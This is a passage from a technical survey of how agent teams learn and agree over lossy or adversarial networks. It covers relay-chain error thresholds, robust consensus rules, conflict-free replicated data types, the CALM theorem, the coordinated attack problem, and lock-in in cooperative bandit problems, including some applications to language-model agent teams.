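How much a surviving message reveals depends on M = 1 − μ₀₁ − μ₁₀, where μ₀₁ and μ₁₀ are the rates at which messages mutate between 0 and 1 at each step. After T steps, the probability that a surviving message is 1 is Mᵀ higher if the truth is 1 than if it is 0. If both mutation rates are 5 percent, M is 0.9, and a surviving message is right 80 percent of the time after 5 steps and 56 percent after 20.

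More sources can make up for this. About npᵀ messages arrive, so the expected number of 1s differs between the two possible truths by npᵀMᵀ. Chance makes that number vary by something of the order of the square root of npᵀ. For the difference to stand out, n must be well above

1/(pᵀM²ᵀ).

Jackson and colleagues proved that this is a sharp threshold as chains grow longer. A receiver with many times more sources than the threshold almost surely learns the truth, and one with many times fewer learns almost nothing.

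For p = M = 0.9, the threshold is about 5 sources at 5 steps and about 560 at 20 steps. Both are order-of-magnitude estimates. With 560 sources at 20 steps and equal mutation rates, about 68 messages arrive, and their majority is right about 84 percent of the time. Altering messages does more harm than dropping them, because M is squared in the formula. At 20 steps, losses alone multiply the number of sources needed by 8, and mutations alone multiply it by 68.

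### Why slight uncertainty is enough to block learning

The threshold assumes that the receiver knows the mutation rates. Over a long chain, the share of 1s among surviving messages approaches

ρ = μ₀₁/(μ₀₁ + μ₁₀),

whatever the truth is. The truth shifts this share by only Mᵀ, so a receiver who is unsure of ρ can mistake a slight bias in the relays for evidence.

In chains of 20 steps with M = 0.9, if the truth is 1 and both mutation rates are 5 percent, 56.1 percent of surviving messages are 1s. If the truth is 0 and the rates are 6.4 percent (0 to 1) and 3.6 percent (1 to 0), the share is also 56.1 percent. A receiver who considers both pairs of rates possible cannot tell these cases apart, even with infinitely many sources, because more messages only make the estimate of the share more precise.

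In general, truth 1 with bias ρ looks the same as truth 0 with bias ρ + Mᵀ/(1 − Mᵀ). With M still at 0.9, the two biases differ by 0.14 at 20 steps and 0.015 at 40. Suppose the receiver knows M but knows only that ρ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. With unlimited sources, it learns nothing in 31 percent of cases at 20 steps and 92 percent at 40, and learns the exact truth in the rest. As the chains get longer, the share of cases in which it learns nothing approaches 100 percent. Jackson and colleagues proved this for any number of sources and any continuous spread of uncertainty about ρ, however narrow.

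This impossibility holds only in the limit of long chains. If Mᵀ is above one half (at most 6 steps for M = 0.9), no bias in the relays can make the messages look as they would if the opposite were true. At 5 steps, at least 59 percent of surviving messages are 1s if the truth is 1, and at most 41 percent if it is 0. Receivers at different distances from the sources can therefore disagree permanently, even if they start with the same prior and reason perfectly.

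Relays may also pass on one answer more readily than the other. For example, robots may report sightings more reliably than empty searches. The arrival of a message is then itself evidence about the truth. If relays forward a 1 with probability 0.9 and a 0 with probability 0.8, and both mutation rates are 5 percent, a message is at least 1.25 times as likely to survive a chain of two or more steps if the truth is 1 as if it is 0. But this evidence has the same weakness, because a small change in the mutation rates affects how many messages survive a long chain more than the truth does.

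### Channels whose errors can be measured

Engineers, unlike people passing on gossip, can often measure a link's error rates by sending known 0s and 1s and counting the errors in each direction. To tell the two cases apart with reasonable confidence at 20 steps, they would need to see about 210 errors, which takes about 4,200 test messages at an error rate of 5 percent. At 40 steps, it takes about 355,000 messages. Measurement therefore solves the problem for chains of moderate length, but the number of messages needed grows exponentially with distance. The rates must also stay the same between the test and the mission, and a jammer or a change in the weather could shift ρ by 0.015 without anyone noticing.

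Checksums help more than measurement does. A relay that checks each message and discards damaged ones turns mutations into losses, so every message that survives is a faithful copy of what the source sent. In the example with 20 steps, this would reduce the threshold from about 560 sources to fewer than 30. Packets can also carry a count of the relays they have passed through. Jackson and colleagues note that a receiver can estimate the mutation rates by comparing messages from different known distances.

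For networks that forward packets unchanged, the theorem therefore matters mostly where links are unprotected. It applies fully when relays rewrite messages, since a checksum cannot detect that a relay misunderstood a report before summarising it. Teams of language models often rewrite messages this way, and their error rates may vary with the content. The best protection for such teams is to forward the source's own words along with any summary, which makes the chain as short as possible.

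### Senders that may say anything

A Byzantine agent may send any message, including different messages to different neighbours. Theorists usually assume the worst case, in which Byzantine agents know the algorithm, the network and the truth, and can coordinate with each other. According to *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (2016), earlier social learning rules fail against such agents because the rules use every message indiscriminately. Repeated averaging also fails, because an agent that keeps announcing 30 degrees and ignores everyone else gradually draws the others' estimates to 30.

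A simple defence is to discard extreme values. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) describes the standard algorithm, called W-MSR (Weighted Mean Subsequence Reduced). The designer chooses F, the largest number of bad neighbours that any honest agent may have. In each round, an agent does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
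3. Among the values below its own, it discards the F smallest in the same way.
4. It averages the rest with its own value.

Suppose F = 1 and an agent that estimates 20.0 degrees receives the values 19.8, 20.1, 20.4 and 35. It discards 19.8 and 35, averages the other two with its own estimate, and moves to 20.2. Plain averaging would have given 23.1.

An agent keeps a false value only if it lies between the values of two honest agents. A false value above all of the honest ones would be among the F largest, so the agent would discard it. This restores the range bound of ordinary averaging, so the honest agents' values stay within the range of their starting values, whatever the bad agents send. Bad agents can still influence where in that range the group settles.

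The rule also discards honest values that happen to be extreme. This is acceptable for thermometers that measure the same room. In the robot search, however, the one robot that has found the target will hold a belief unlike all the others, and that is the belief the other robots most need to receive.

*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) shows that W-MSR leads the honest agents to agree if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. When all n agents can hear one another, the network is n/2-robust (rounded up), and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) notes that no network of n agents can be more robust. For this condition to guarantee agreement, a group therefore needs at least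 five agents to tolerate one bad neighbour and nine to tolerate two.

A network can have many links and still never reach agreement under W-MSR. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) gives an example that would stay connected unless half its agents failed. With ten agents, such a network could consist of two groups of five, where each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to one partner in the other. If one group starts at 18 degrees and the other at 22, each agent receives only one outlying value, its partner's, and discards it. The groups therefore never agree, even though no agent sends a false value and every message arrives.

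Lost messages remove links, so they can also break the robustness condition. *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* (2022) considers robots whose links work only with some probability, and notes that one can then calculate only the probability that the network is robust enough. Agreement can therefore be predicted but not guaranteed, while the range bound still holds as long as no honest agent has more than F bad neighbours.

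### Taking the lowest belief

*A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning* (Mitra, Richards and Sundaram, 2019) replaces averaging beliefs about hypotheses with taking their minimum. Each agent keeps one set of beliefs based only on its own observations and a second set that it shares. To update its shared belief in each hypothesis, it takes the lowest of its private belief, its previous shared belief and its neighbours' shared beliefs, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If any agent can rule out a hypothesis, its low belief in that hypothesis spreads through the network. Double counting is not a problem, because a second copy of the same low belief does not change the minimum.

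Under the minimum rule, if the true hypothesis is on the list and the network stays sufficiently connected over time, each agent's belief in a false hypothesis shrinks at least as fast as the best-informed agent's would alone. In one simulation, only one of five agents had an informative sensor, and each reading shifted the log odds by 0.087 on average. The minimum rule lets all five agents learn at that rate, while weighted pooling cuts it to a fifth. But the minimum rule does not add up evidence from several sensors, so five equally good sensors guarantee no higher rate than one. Labelled evidence from all five would give five times the rate.

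The rule also requires one hypothesis that fits everyone's observations. In the example of the tank that sounds like a personnel carrier, the camera data would keep ruling out "carrier" and the microphone data would keep ruling out "tank".

Without further protection, a single liar could use the minimum to rule out the truth. Multiplying beliefs gives every agent a similar power, which Kayaalp and colleagues call a veto, because if one agent assigns a hypothesis zero probability, the whole group comes to do the same. Averaging the probabilities instead removes this veto and can be more robust to attack, but the agents learn more slowly.

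In Mitra and colleagues' method, each agent withstands up to f bad neighbours by discarding the f highest and f lowest of its neighbours' beliefs in each hypothesis before taking the minimum. An agent with fewer than 2f + 1 neighbours relies only on its own observations. They proved that all honest agents then learn the truth with probability 1, and at least as fast as the least informative honest agent that can tell the hypotheses apart.

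This requires spare sensors as well as spare links. For every pair of hypotheses, any group of agents that cannot tell the two apart must include at least one member with 2f + 1 or more neighbours outside the group. So if any agent depends on others to distinguish a tank from a carrier, at least three agents must be able to do so themselves for the network to withstand one liar. A designer can check the condition efficiently before the system runs.

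In a simulation with nine agents and three hypotheses, one agent assigned the true hypothesis a probability of only 10 percent from step 20 onwards. Agents that averaged probabilities or their logarithms did not recover, while those that used the filtered minimum learned the truth.

The proof for the filtered rule covers only networks whose links never change. An agent with four neighbours and a delivery rate of 0.7 hears from at least three of them in 65 percent of rounds. If it applied the rule to whatever arrived, it would use only its own observations in the other 35 percent. An agent without a useful sensor would then return to its starting belief each time, unless it had stored its neighbours' earlier messages.

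## Merge rules whose result does not depend on delivery

If agents keep every observation with its label, they can use all their evidence and count each observation only once. They will reach the same conclusion regardless of the order or number of times messages arrive, as long as each observation reaches every agent at least once. Predicting this agreement is the strongest forecast a designer can make without knowing the observations, because the network then affects only how long the agents must wait.

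### Adding totals and combining sets

Suppose robots A, B and C want to know whether the target is in the north. Their readings are worth +1, +2 and −1 bits, so the correct total is +2 bits, or 80 percent. Each robot could keep a single total and add every total it receives. Alternatively, it could keep a set of labelled readings, merge sets by taking their union, and add up the readings only when it needs a belief. C's result is then as follows:

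| Messages in order | C adds totals | C takes unions |
|---|---|---|
| A to B, B to C | +2 (80%) | +2 (80%) |
| A to B, B to C twice | +5 (97%) | +2 (80%) |
| A to B, A to C, B to C | +3 (89%) | +2 (80%) |
| B to C, A to B, B to C | +4 (94%) | +2 (80%) |

The union works because it has three properties. If m(x, y) is the result of merging x and y, then m is:

- commutative if m(x, y) = m(y, x), so the order of two items doesn't matter
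- associative if m(m(x, y), z) = m(x, m(y, z)), so it doesn't matter whether B combines A's data with its own before forwarding them
- idempotent if m(x, x) = x, so a repeated item changes nothing.

A merge with all three properties gives the same result for any two sequences of messages that contain the same items. Addition is commutative and associative but not idempotent, so a duplicate message can change the result. Averaging two numbers is commutative and idempotent but not associative. If an agent averages 0 with 0 and then averages the result with 1, it gets 0.5, but if it averages 0 with the average of 0 and 1, it gets 0.25. Taking the maximum or minimum of two numbers has all three properties, but if agents take the minimum of their beliefs and then rescale, as in the rule at the end of the previous section, the merge is no longer associative.

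Labels let agents recognize copies of a reading, but different readings may still not be independent. If fog causes the same error in A's and B's readings, the union still counts them as two.

### Conflict-free replicated data types

*Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues, 2011) turned this idea into a general method for computers that each keep a copy of shared data. In one version, each computer updates its own copy immediately, occasionally sends the whole copy to others, and merges the copies it receives into its own. Updates can only move a copy upwards in some ordering, such as from a smaller set to a larger one that contains it. A merge produces the smallest state that includes both copies, so merging is commutative, associative and idempotent.

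With these merge rules, any two computers that have received the same updates provably hold equivalent data. The proof allows for computers crashing, the network splitting and reconnecting, and links losing any number of messages as long as some keep getting through. While the network is split, each part converges separately. The proof assumes that no computer sends false information.

Every message contains the sender's whole state, so a lost message only causes a delay. If each message on a link has an independent 70 percent chance of arriving, the probability that a particular observation is still missing after five messages is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent.

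Some data types need much less space than a full set of observations. To count sightings, for instance, each robot can keep a list with one entry per robot and increase only its own entry. When a robot receives another robot's list, it keeps the larger value for each entry. The total count is the sum of the entries. If a robot holding (4, 2, 5) receives an old list (3, 2, 0), its list does not change and its count stays at 11.

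Log odds can fall as well as rise, so taking the maximum would not merge them correctly. Shapiro and colleagues build a counter that can go down from two that only go up, and the same method works here. Each robot keeps one total for evidence in favour of "north" and another for evidence against it. Ten robots then need only 20 numbers to pool all their evidence exactly, however long they observe, but they can no longer remove an individual bad reading.

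Deletions work similarly. An agent keeps a set of added items and a set of removed ones, known as tombstones, and ignores any item that appears in both. The withdrawal "false alarm" therefore cancels the sighting "target at the bridge" even if the withdrawal arrives first.

Sometimes one agent adds an item while another removes it. The designer can let either action win, and Shapiro and colleagues point out that the agents' copies converge in both cases. Whether the agents agree on the right answer depends on the designer's choice.

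### Conclusions that a late message can overturn

Even if the final set of observations doesn't depend on delivery, an agent may act before it has the whole set. The CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity", identifies which conclusions an agent can safely act on early. Hellerstein proposed it as a conjecture in 2010, and Ameloot and colleagues proved a version for database queries in *Relational transducers for declarative networking* (2010).

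A program P is monotonic if additional input can add to its conclusions but never remove any. That is, if S and T are sets of inputs and S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T). According to the theorem, a program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Coordination here means the messages agents need to confirm that there is no more input to receive, even if one of them already holds all the data.

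Suppose a conclusion follows from a set of observations S but not from a larger set T that contains S. An agent that has only S cannot tell whether the rest of T exists elsewhere. If it draws the conclusion immediately, it will be wrong whenever the rest exists. If it first checks with the others, it is coordinating. A monotonic program doesn't have this problem, because whatever follows from S also follows from T.

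*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) illustrates the difference with two tasks in computer systems. The first is detecting a deadlock, which is a circle of programs, each waiting for the next. Once a machine has found such a circle, further information about which programs are waiting for which cannot overturn the finding. The second is deleting unused objects. Before deleting one, a machine must establish that no other machine refers to it, and a single late message could show that one does.

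The same distinction applies to the conclusions of a robot team:

| Conclusion | Can a late message overturn it? |
|---|---|
| Someone reported the target | No |
| At least three robots reported it | No |
| Nobody reported it | Yes |
| More robots have voted for A than for B | Yes |
| A has the votes of more than half the team | No, if votes are final |
| Someone reported it and has not withdrawn the report | Yes |

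The last row shows a drawback of tombstones. The merged sets still don't depend on the order of messages, but a robot may act on a sighting before it learns that the sender has already withdrawn it.

Suppose A and B vote "north", C votes "south", and C must announce the majority by a deadline. Each vote reaches C with probability 0.7. If C announces whichever answer is ahead, and its own answer in a tie, it correctly announces "north" only when both votes arrive, which happens 49 percent of the time. Otherwise it announces "south". If C instead waits until one answer has two of the three votes, it never announces the wrong majority. In 51 percent of runs it has nothing to announce at the deadline, but if A and B keep resending their votes, C will eventually announce "north".

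*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) analyses a similar election with three voters. Reporting that there is no winner yet is safe if everyone understands that one may still emerge. But closing the polls early requires coordination, because it rules out results that were still possible. A deadline has the same effect on a robot team. The paper also extends the theorem to tasks with several acceptable outputs, such as choosing a leader. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) proves the theorem for distributed computation in general, not only for databases.

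Agents that weigh evidence can also wait until no missing evidence could reverse their conclusion. Suppose each of three robots sends one reading worth at most 2 bits for or against "north". A robot with readings of +1 and +2 can conclude "north" immediately, since the missing reading can lower the total only to +1. A robot with only the +1 must wait, because the other two readings could bring the total down to −3.

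Another solution is for each sender to list everything the receiver should have. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe an online shop that delays checkout until it has processed every change on a list sent by the customer's browser. Similarly, a robot could finish its search by sending the serial numbers of all its reports. Once a receiver has every robot's list and all the listed reports, and none mentions the target, it can safely conclude that nobody reported it. But the receiver must know which robots are in the team, and if one crashes before sending its list, the others could wait forever.

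In *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, Ju (2026) tested the distinction on teams of language-model agents. In the uncoordinated version, each agent saw only its own part of a task, and a program joined their outputs. Ju ran ten tasks ten times each with three models. Four monotonic tasks, such as writing separate feature specifications, gave valid results in 90 to 100 percent of runs. Two tasks that depended on the order of steps gave valid results in 60 to 100 percent. Four tasks that divided a shared resource, such as a budget, failed every time. Coordination fixed most of these failures but used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that models process.

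Agents that cannot see one another's budget requests will almost inevitably exceed a shared budget, so we can't infer from the experiment what happens when only some messages fail. The classification also depends on how the designer divides the task. When Ju reclassified ten business tasks under other reasonable assumptions, three changed category.

### Agreeing without knowing it

Two robots that merge labelled observations will eventually hold the same belief if their messages keep getting through. But they may never be certain that they agree, which matters if they must act together.

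Halpern and Moses (1990) study the coordinated attack problem in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. Two generals are camped on opposite hills and will win only if they attack at the same time. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too, and neither attacks if no message arrives.

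No exchange of messages can solve this. Suppose some plans work, and take one that needs the fewest messages to arrive. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the choice of a plan that needs the fewest. Generals who require this guarantee can therefore never attack, even if every message arrives.

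A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge. Each message that arrives adds only one more level of knowing what the other general knows, but common knowledge requires infinitely many levels. Halpern and Moses proved that if messages can always get lost, communication cannot create any common knowledge that would not have arisen without it. The same holds if every message eventually arrives but delays have no upper limit.

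A weaker requirement is that if one general attacks, the other must eventually attack too, but not necessarily at the same time. This is still impossible to guarantee if messages can be lost for good. It can be guaranteed if every message is sure to arrive, even at an unknown time, because the first general can send the order, attack, and rely on the other to follow. Full common knowledge is possible if delivery takes a fixed time, or if the generals share a clock and know the maximum delay. In the second case, a message marked "sent at noon" becomes common knowledge at noon plus the maximum delay.

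Over lossy links, the generals can still attack together with high probability. If the first general sends the order with five messengers, each of whom gets through 70 percent of the time, and then attacks regardless, he has about a 0.2 percent chance of attacking alone. A designer can make this risk as small as they like but cannot remove it. If two robots must lift a heavy beam together, the designer should therefore also plan for only one of them starting.

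### Storage, bandwidth and false entries

Ten robots that each record one labelled observation per second produce 864,000 observations a day. Under the simplest scheme, every robot stores all of them and keeps sending the full set. *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Almeida, 2023) covers a delta-based variation, in which agents send recent changes instead of their whole state. This reduces bandwidth but not the number of observations they must store.

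Agents can't simply delete old entries. If a robot discards a tombstone (the record that a sighting was withdrawn) too early, a late copy of the sighting will look new. Shapiro and colleagues describe a method that discards an entry only after every agent has received it. A single crashed agent can stop this clean-up indefinitely, though the others can continue to merge their data.

False entries spread as reliably as true ones. If a damaged message changes a robot's entry in the sighting counter from 5 to 5,000, every receiver keeps the larger number, and no later message from an honest robot will lower it. A union of labelled readings is easier to repair, because an agent that discovers a false reading can withdraw it by its label. But a dishonest agent can invent any number of labels, or send different readings to different neighbours under the same label.

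### Tests on model parameters and agent memory

In *Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types for Neural Network Model Merging*, Gillespie (2026) examined 26 methods of combining the parameters of trained models. In tests on small matrices, 21 methods were commutative and 14 were idempotent, but only one was associative, and none had all three properties. On parameters from two real language models, two or three methods passed all the tests within rounding error. One of these failed on a larger sample of the same parameters.

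Gillespie's solution separates collecting the models from combining them. Each computer collects labelled models by set union. It then sorts the full set by a code calculated from each model's contents and combines the models in that order. Any random seed the method uses also comes from the set. Computers with the same models therefore perform exactly the same calculation.

In one test, 100 simulated computers each contributed a matrix of 262,144 numbers. Under 20 random message orders, all of them reached results identical to the last bit. In another, Gillespie split the computers into ten isolated groups, which reached ten different results. After the groups were reconnected, all 100 computers agreed. All the experiments ran on one type of processor, and different hardware might round numbers differently. Storage is also a serious problem, since a set of 100 models with 7.24 billion parameters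 each takes about 1.45 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

A merge rule whose result doesn't depend on delivery can still weight models arbitrarily. Some methods combine only two models at a time, so with equal weights at each step, the last of three models gets 50 percent of the influence and the other two get 25 percent each. The sorting code determines which model comes last, regardless of quality, so a designer who hasn't seen the models cannot know which one will have the most influence.

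*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that when many language-model agents read and write the same memory at once, the memory has the known faults of replicated data. Summaries make this worse, because a language model's summary guarantees none of the three properties. The model may emphasise different points if the reports arrive in a different order, and a detail it drops from an early summary cannot return in a later one. It may also treat a second copy of a report as confirmation of the first. Agents can avoid these problems by merging the labelled reports rather than the summaries and writing summaries only for reading, though two agents may still summarise the same reports differently.

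Volkov, Li and Luo (2026), in *StateFuse*, built a memory of this kind, which stores claims and withdrawals permanently and merges them by union. It was right on 97.5 percent of 282 questions about conflicting facts, but a memory that kept only the latest claim did equally well, because the latest claim was often correct. StateFuse also showed agents every contradiction, while the latest-claim memory showed none. When the system was set to decline to answer if the conflict was close, its accuracy fell to 64.9 percent, while wrong answers fell only from 2.5 to 2.1 percent of all questions.

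Seeing contradictions helped more in a simulated task where agents could check a claim before acting. Agents whose memory kept the conflicting claims always succeeded, while those whose memory kept a single claim succeeded 60 percent of the time and acted confidently on a false claim the other 40 percent. A plain list of all the conflicting values worked as well as StateFuse, so the benefit came from keeping the contradictions, not from the rest of StateFuse's design.

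An agent using StateFuse can withdraw a claim by its content even if it doesn't know the claim's label. The withdrawal also cancels matching claims that arrive later, which makes the result independent of message order. But if an agent withdraws "the bridge is open" and the bridge later reopens, the rule will suppress the new report unless the claim includes a date.

*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead resolves conflicts as agents write to the memory, using fixed rules where possible and a language model otherwise. On 75 questions with conflicting sources, it was right 97 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the best method that combined the agents' final answers. However, the language model's decisions may not be associative or even repeatable, so two copies of the memory that receive the same claims in different orders could reach different answers.

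## Agents that choose what to observe: how one lost message can persist

Merge rules can make agents agree about the evidence they have gathered, but agents often choose what to gather next based on what they already believe. Farr and colleagues' search robots always walk towards their most probable cell, so a team that settles on a wrong cell also stops looking elsewhere. In the earlier models, sensors kept reporting regardless of what the agents believed, and the effects of individual losses averaged out. When beliefs determine what agents observe, two runs that differ by one message can go on to collect different evidence and never converge. The conclusion is then path-dependent, meaning it depends on early luck as well as on the truth.

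### A good option dropped for good

Suppose a team of delivery drones has a familiar route that succeeds 55 percent of the time and a new route with an unknown success rate. The drones have tried the new route three times, succeeding, failing, then succeeding again. If they start from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally probable, their estimate after s successes in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Their estimate for the new route is therefore 3/5, or 60 percent, which is higher than 55 percent, so they keep trying it.

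If the report of one success gets lost, the estimate for the new route is 2/4, or 0.50. A team that always picks the higher estimate then returns to the familiar route. Flights on that route provide no data about the new one, so its estimate stays at 0.50 forever. This is called lock-in: the group no longer gathers the evidence that could correct its conclusion.

Losing the report of the failure would do less harm. The estimate would rise to 3/4, so the drones would keep flying the new route, and further flights would correct the error. Mistakes are therefore more likely to last when they make an option look worse than when they make it look better. Counting the failure twice also gives an estimate of 0.50 (3/6), so a duplicated message can cause lock-in too.

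Suppose one drone now decides for the whole team and receives each of the three reports with probability 0.7. It drops the new route if it receives no success reports, or only one along with the failure report. This happens in 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.7 ≈ 38 percent of runs, even though the three flights are the same in every run.

If the missing report arrives later, the estimate returns to 0.60 and the drones resume their trials. Merging labelled observations therefore undoes this kind of lock-in, although the team still lacks results from the flights it didn't make in the meantime. Lock-in can also happen when every message arrives. If the new route's true success rate is 65 percent, the fourth flight has a 35 percent chance of failing, which would lower the estimate to 3/6 and make the team drop the better route. Counting later flights, the team eventually drops it in more than 60 percent of runs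 with perfect links, and in every run where the report is lost.

### The price of exploration

A group can avoid lock-in by deliberately trying the option that currently looks worse. Suppose the drones do this on 5 percent of flights, and deliveries succeed 10 percentage points more often on one route than on the other. Once the drones know which route is better, continuing to explore loses 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 deliveries per flight, or 50 in 10,000 flights. Lock-in on the worse route would lose up to 1,000. Leaving aside the time it takes to learn, exploring therefore gives more deliveries on average if the risk of such lock-in is above about 5 percent.

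Researchers call repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". They measure performance by regret, the expected reward that the agents lose by not always choosing the best option. If the best option pays μ* on average and the option chosen in round t pays μ(t), the regret after T rounds is

Regret(T) = μ* × T − E[μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(T)].

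With a fixed exploration rate, regret grows in proportion to T. A better method gives each option a bonus that shrinks as the group tries it more often. The group picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), which is the option's average payoff plus a bonus of √(η/n). Here n is the number of times the group has tried the option, and η controls the size of the bonus.

If η is ln T and the new route succeeds only 45 percent of the time, the drones stop trying it when the bonus falls below 0.10, which takes about 100 × ln T trials. That is about 920 trials and 92 lost deliveries over 10,000 flights, or 1,380 trials and 138 lost deliveries over a million. Exploring on 5 percent of flights would lose 50 and 5,000 deliveries, respectively. The UCB rule loses more deliveries on the short mission but far fewer on the long one, because its regret grows only with the logarithm of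 T.

The bonus has to grow with the length of the mission. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) study agents who arrive one at a time, see every earlier result, and choose between two options. If η stays fixed however many agents come, the probability that none of them ever chooses the better option is at least of the order of e^(−cη) for some constant c. Expected regret then grows in proportion to T. For agents who use no bonus and start with N₀ trials of each option, the probability is at least of the order of 1/√N₀, so multiplying the initial trials by 100 lowers this bound only tenfold. The bound holds as long as the gap between the options is small compared with 1/√N₀.

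Only some of the agents need to explore. If a fraction q of them use the bonus and the rest stay within the same confidence range, regret is at most on the order of T × e^(−cη) + η/q. If one agent in ten explores, the second term is ten times larger than if all of them did, but the first term, which comes from lock-in, is of the same order.

In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026), each agent makes a fixed number of consecutive choices before the next agent takes over, so it can benefit from its own exploration. The agents do explore within their own turns, but lock-in still happens with positive probability and average regret still grows in proportion to time. Both papers assume that every agent sees the full history. Lost messages leave agents with only part of it, a case the 2026 paper calls an important open question even when each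 agent chooses only once.

Language-model agents may need prompting to explore. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models did not explore reliably in bandit problems without help, such as instructions to reason step by step. It also cites a study in which reasoning models explored much as people do when payoffs stayed fixed, but fell short of people when payoffs changed.

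### Cooperative bandits over unreliable links

In a cooperative bandit, several agents face the same options over many rounds and share their results, so each needs to explore less. Madhushani, Dubey and colleagues (2021), in *One More Step Towards Reality*, give each agent a UCB rule that uses all the results it has received. If all N agents can hear one another and each message arrives with probability p, the main term in their bound on the group's total regret is proportional to

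(N − p(N − 1)) × log T / Δ,

where Δ is the gap between the best option and an inferior one (with several inferior options, the terms add up). For ten agents, the factor in front is 1 with perfect delivery, 3.7 at a delivery rate of 0.7, and 10 with no communication. Losses make the group repeat exploration that others have already done, but regret still grows only logarithmically, because each agent keeps exploring on its own.

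Delays do less harm. With ten agents, an average delay of 10 rounds per message, and T equal to 10,000, the bound rises by about 18 for an inferior option with a gap of 0.1. Altered messages are worse, because when an attacker can change each reported reward by up to a fixed amount, the bound for a more robust algorithm contains a term proportional to T.

More reliable links can make a group perform worse. Agents with many neighbours learn quickly and stop exploring, so their poorly connected neighbours mostly hear about the option that already looks best and have to explore the others themselves. In simulations on uneven networks, Madhushani and colleagues found that the group's performance went up and down as the delivery rate rose. They propose having well-connected agents discard some messages at random, so that every agent receives about the same number.

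Exploration alone isn't enough when an option pays different agents differently. Suppose option X pays 0.9 to agent 1 and 0.1 to agent 2, while option Y pays 0.6 to both. Y is better for the team, with an average of 0.6 against 0.5 for X, but agent 1 can't discover this from its own results however long it explores. *Distributed Multi-Agent Bandits Over Erdős-Rényi Random Networks* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem when each link works with probability p in each round. The agents try all remaining options equally often, average their estimates with those of their neighbours, and eliminate an option only when another looks better by more than a margin of error. The margin allows for information that hasn't yet spread through the network. For any p above zero, regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, T, with extra terms proportional to 1/p, so halving p doubles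 these terms. If the network has two parts that can never communicate, regret can grow in proportion to T.

The best option may also change during the mission. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) constructs a case in which only one agent learns of each change at first, and distant agents keep choosing the old option until the news arrives. If the gap is 0.1 and the news takes 20 rounds to reach them, each distant agent loses at least 0.3 in expected reward per change. Delay matters more if payoffs can change arbitrarily from round to round. For this case, *Individual Regret in Cooperative Nonstochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) cites a bound on average regret of order √((d + αK/N)T), leaving out logarithmic factors, where N is the number of agents, K is the number of options, messages take d rounds to arrive, and α is the size of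 the largest set of agents with no direct links among them. For ten agents who can all hear one another and two options, raising d from 1 to 5 roughly doubles the bound.

A designer can use these results to forecast how much reward the group will lose, but not which option each agent will favour at a given time. Suppose ten agents make 1,000 choices each and the group's regret is 100. One agent could have chosen an option that is worse by 0.1 every time while the other nine made no mistakes, or all ten could have chosen an option that is worse by 0.01 every time. Logarithmic regret implies that wrong choices become rare in the long run, but when two options are nearly equal, wrong choices may still be common when the mission ends.

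### When less communication helps

Lost messages can also prevent lock-in. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives an example with four medical researchers, who put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Only the last two, C and D, think it is probably better, so only they test it. The new treatment is in fact better, but C and D each get a misleading result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. When all four researchers see both results, their beliefs fall to 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent, and nobody tests the treatment again. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent.

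If C's report to D had been lost, D would still have been 56 percent confident in the treatment. D would have run another experiment, and its result could have corrected the error. Losing the report would have kept the search for evidence going, whereas the lost message in the drone example ended it. Whether a loss helps depends on what the message contained, which the designer can't know beforehand.

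Something similar happened with peptic ulcers. In 1954, a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, probably because the stain it used shows the relevant species poorly. For about two decades afterward, most researchers neglected the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers.

Zollman simulated groups of up to about ten researchers, 10,000 times for each network. Groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher hears only two neighbours, found the better treatment more often than fully connected groups, where everyone hears everyone, but took much longer. Among all networks of up to six researchers, those with fewer links tended to be more reliable and slower. Sparse networks have an advantage because bad luck in one place doesn't discourage everyone at once. When only one of six researchers was still testing the new treatment, a fully connected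 group was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to have nobody testing it in the next round.

The effect occurs in the model only in a narrow range of cases. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with other settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). Zollman had used success rates of 50 and 50.1 percent, which are very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage was below 2 percentage points when the better treatment's success rate was 51 percent, and it had vanished at 52.5 percent. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected network found the better treatment in 99.12 percent of runs, after 20 rounds on average. The ring found it in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

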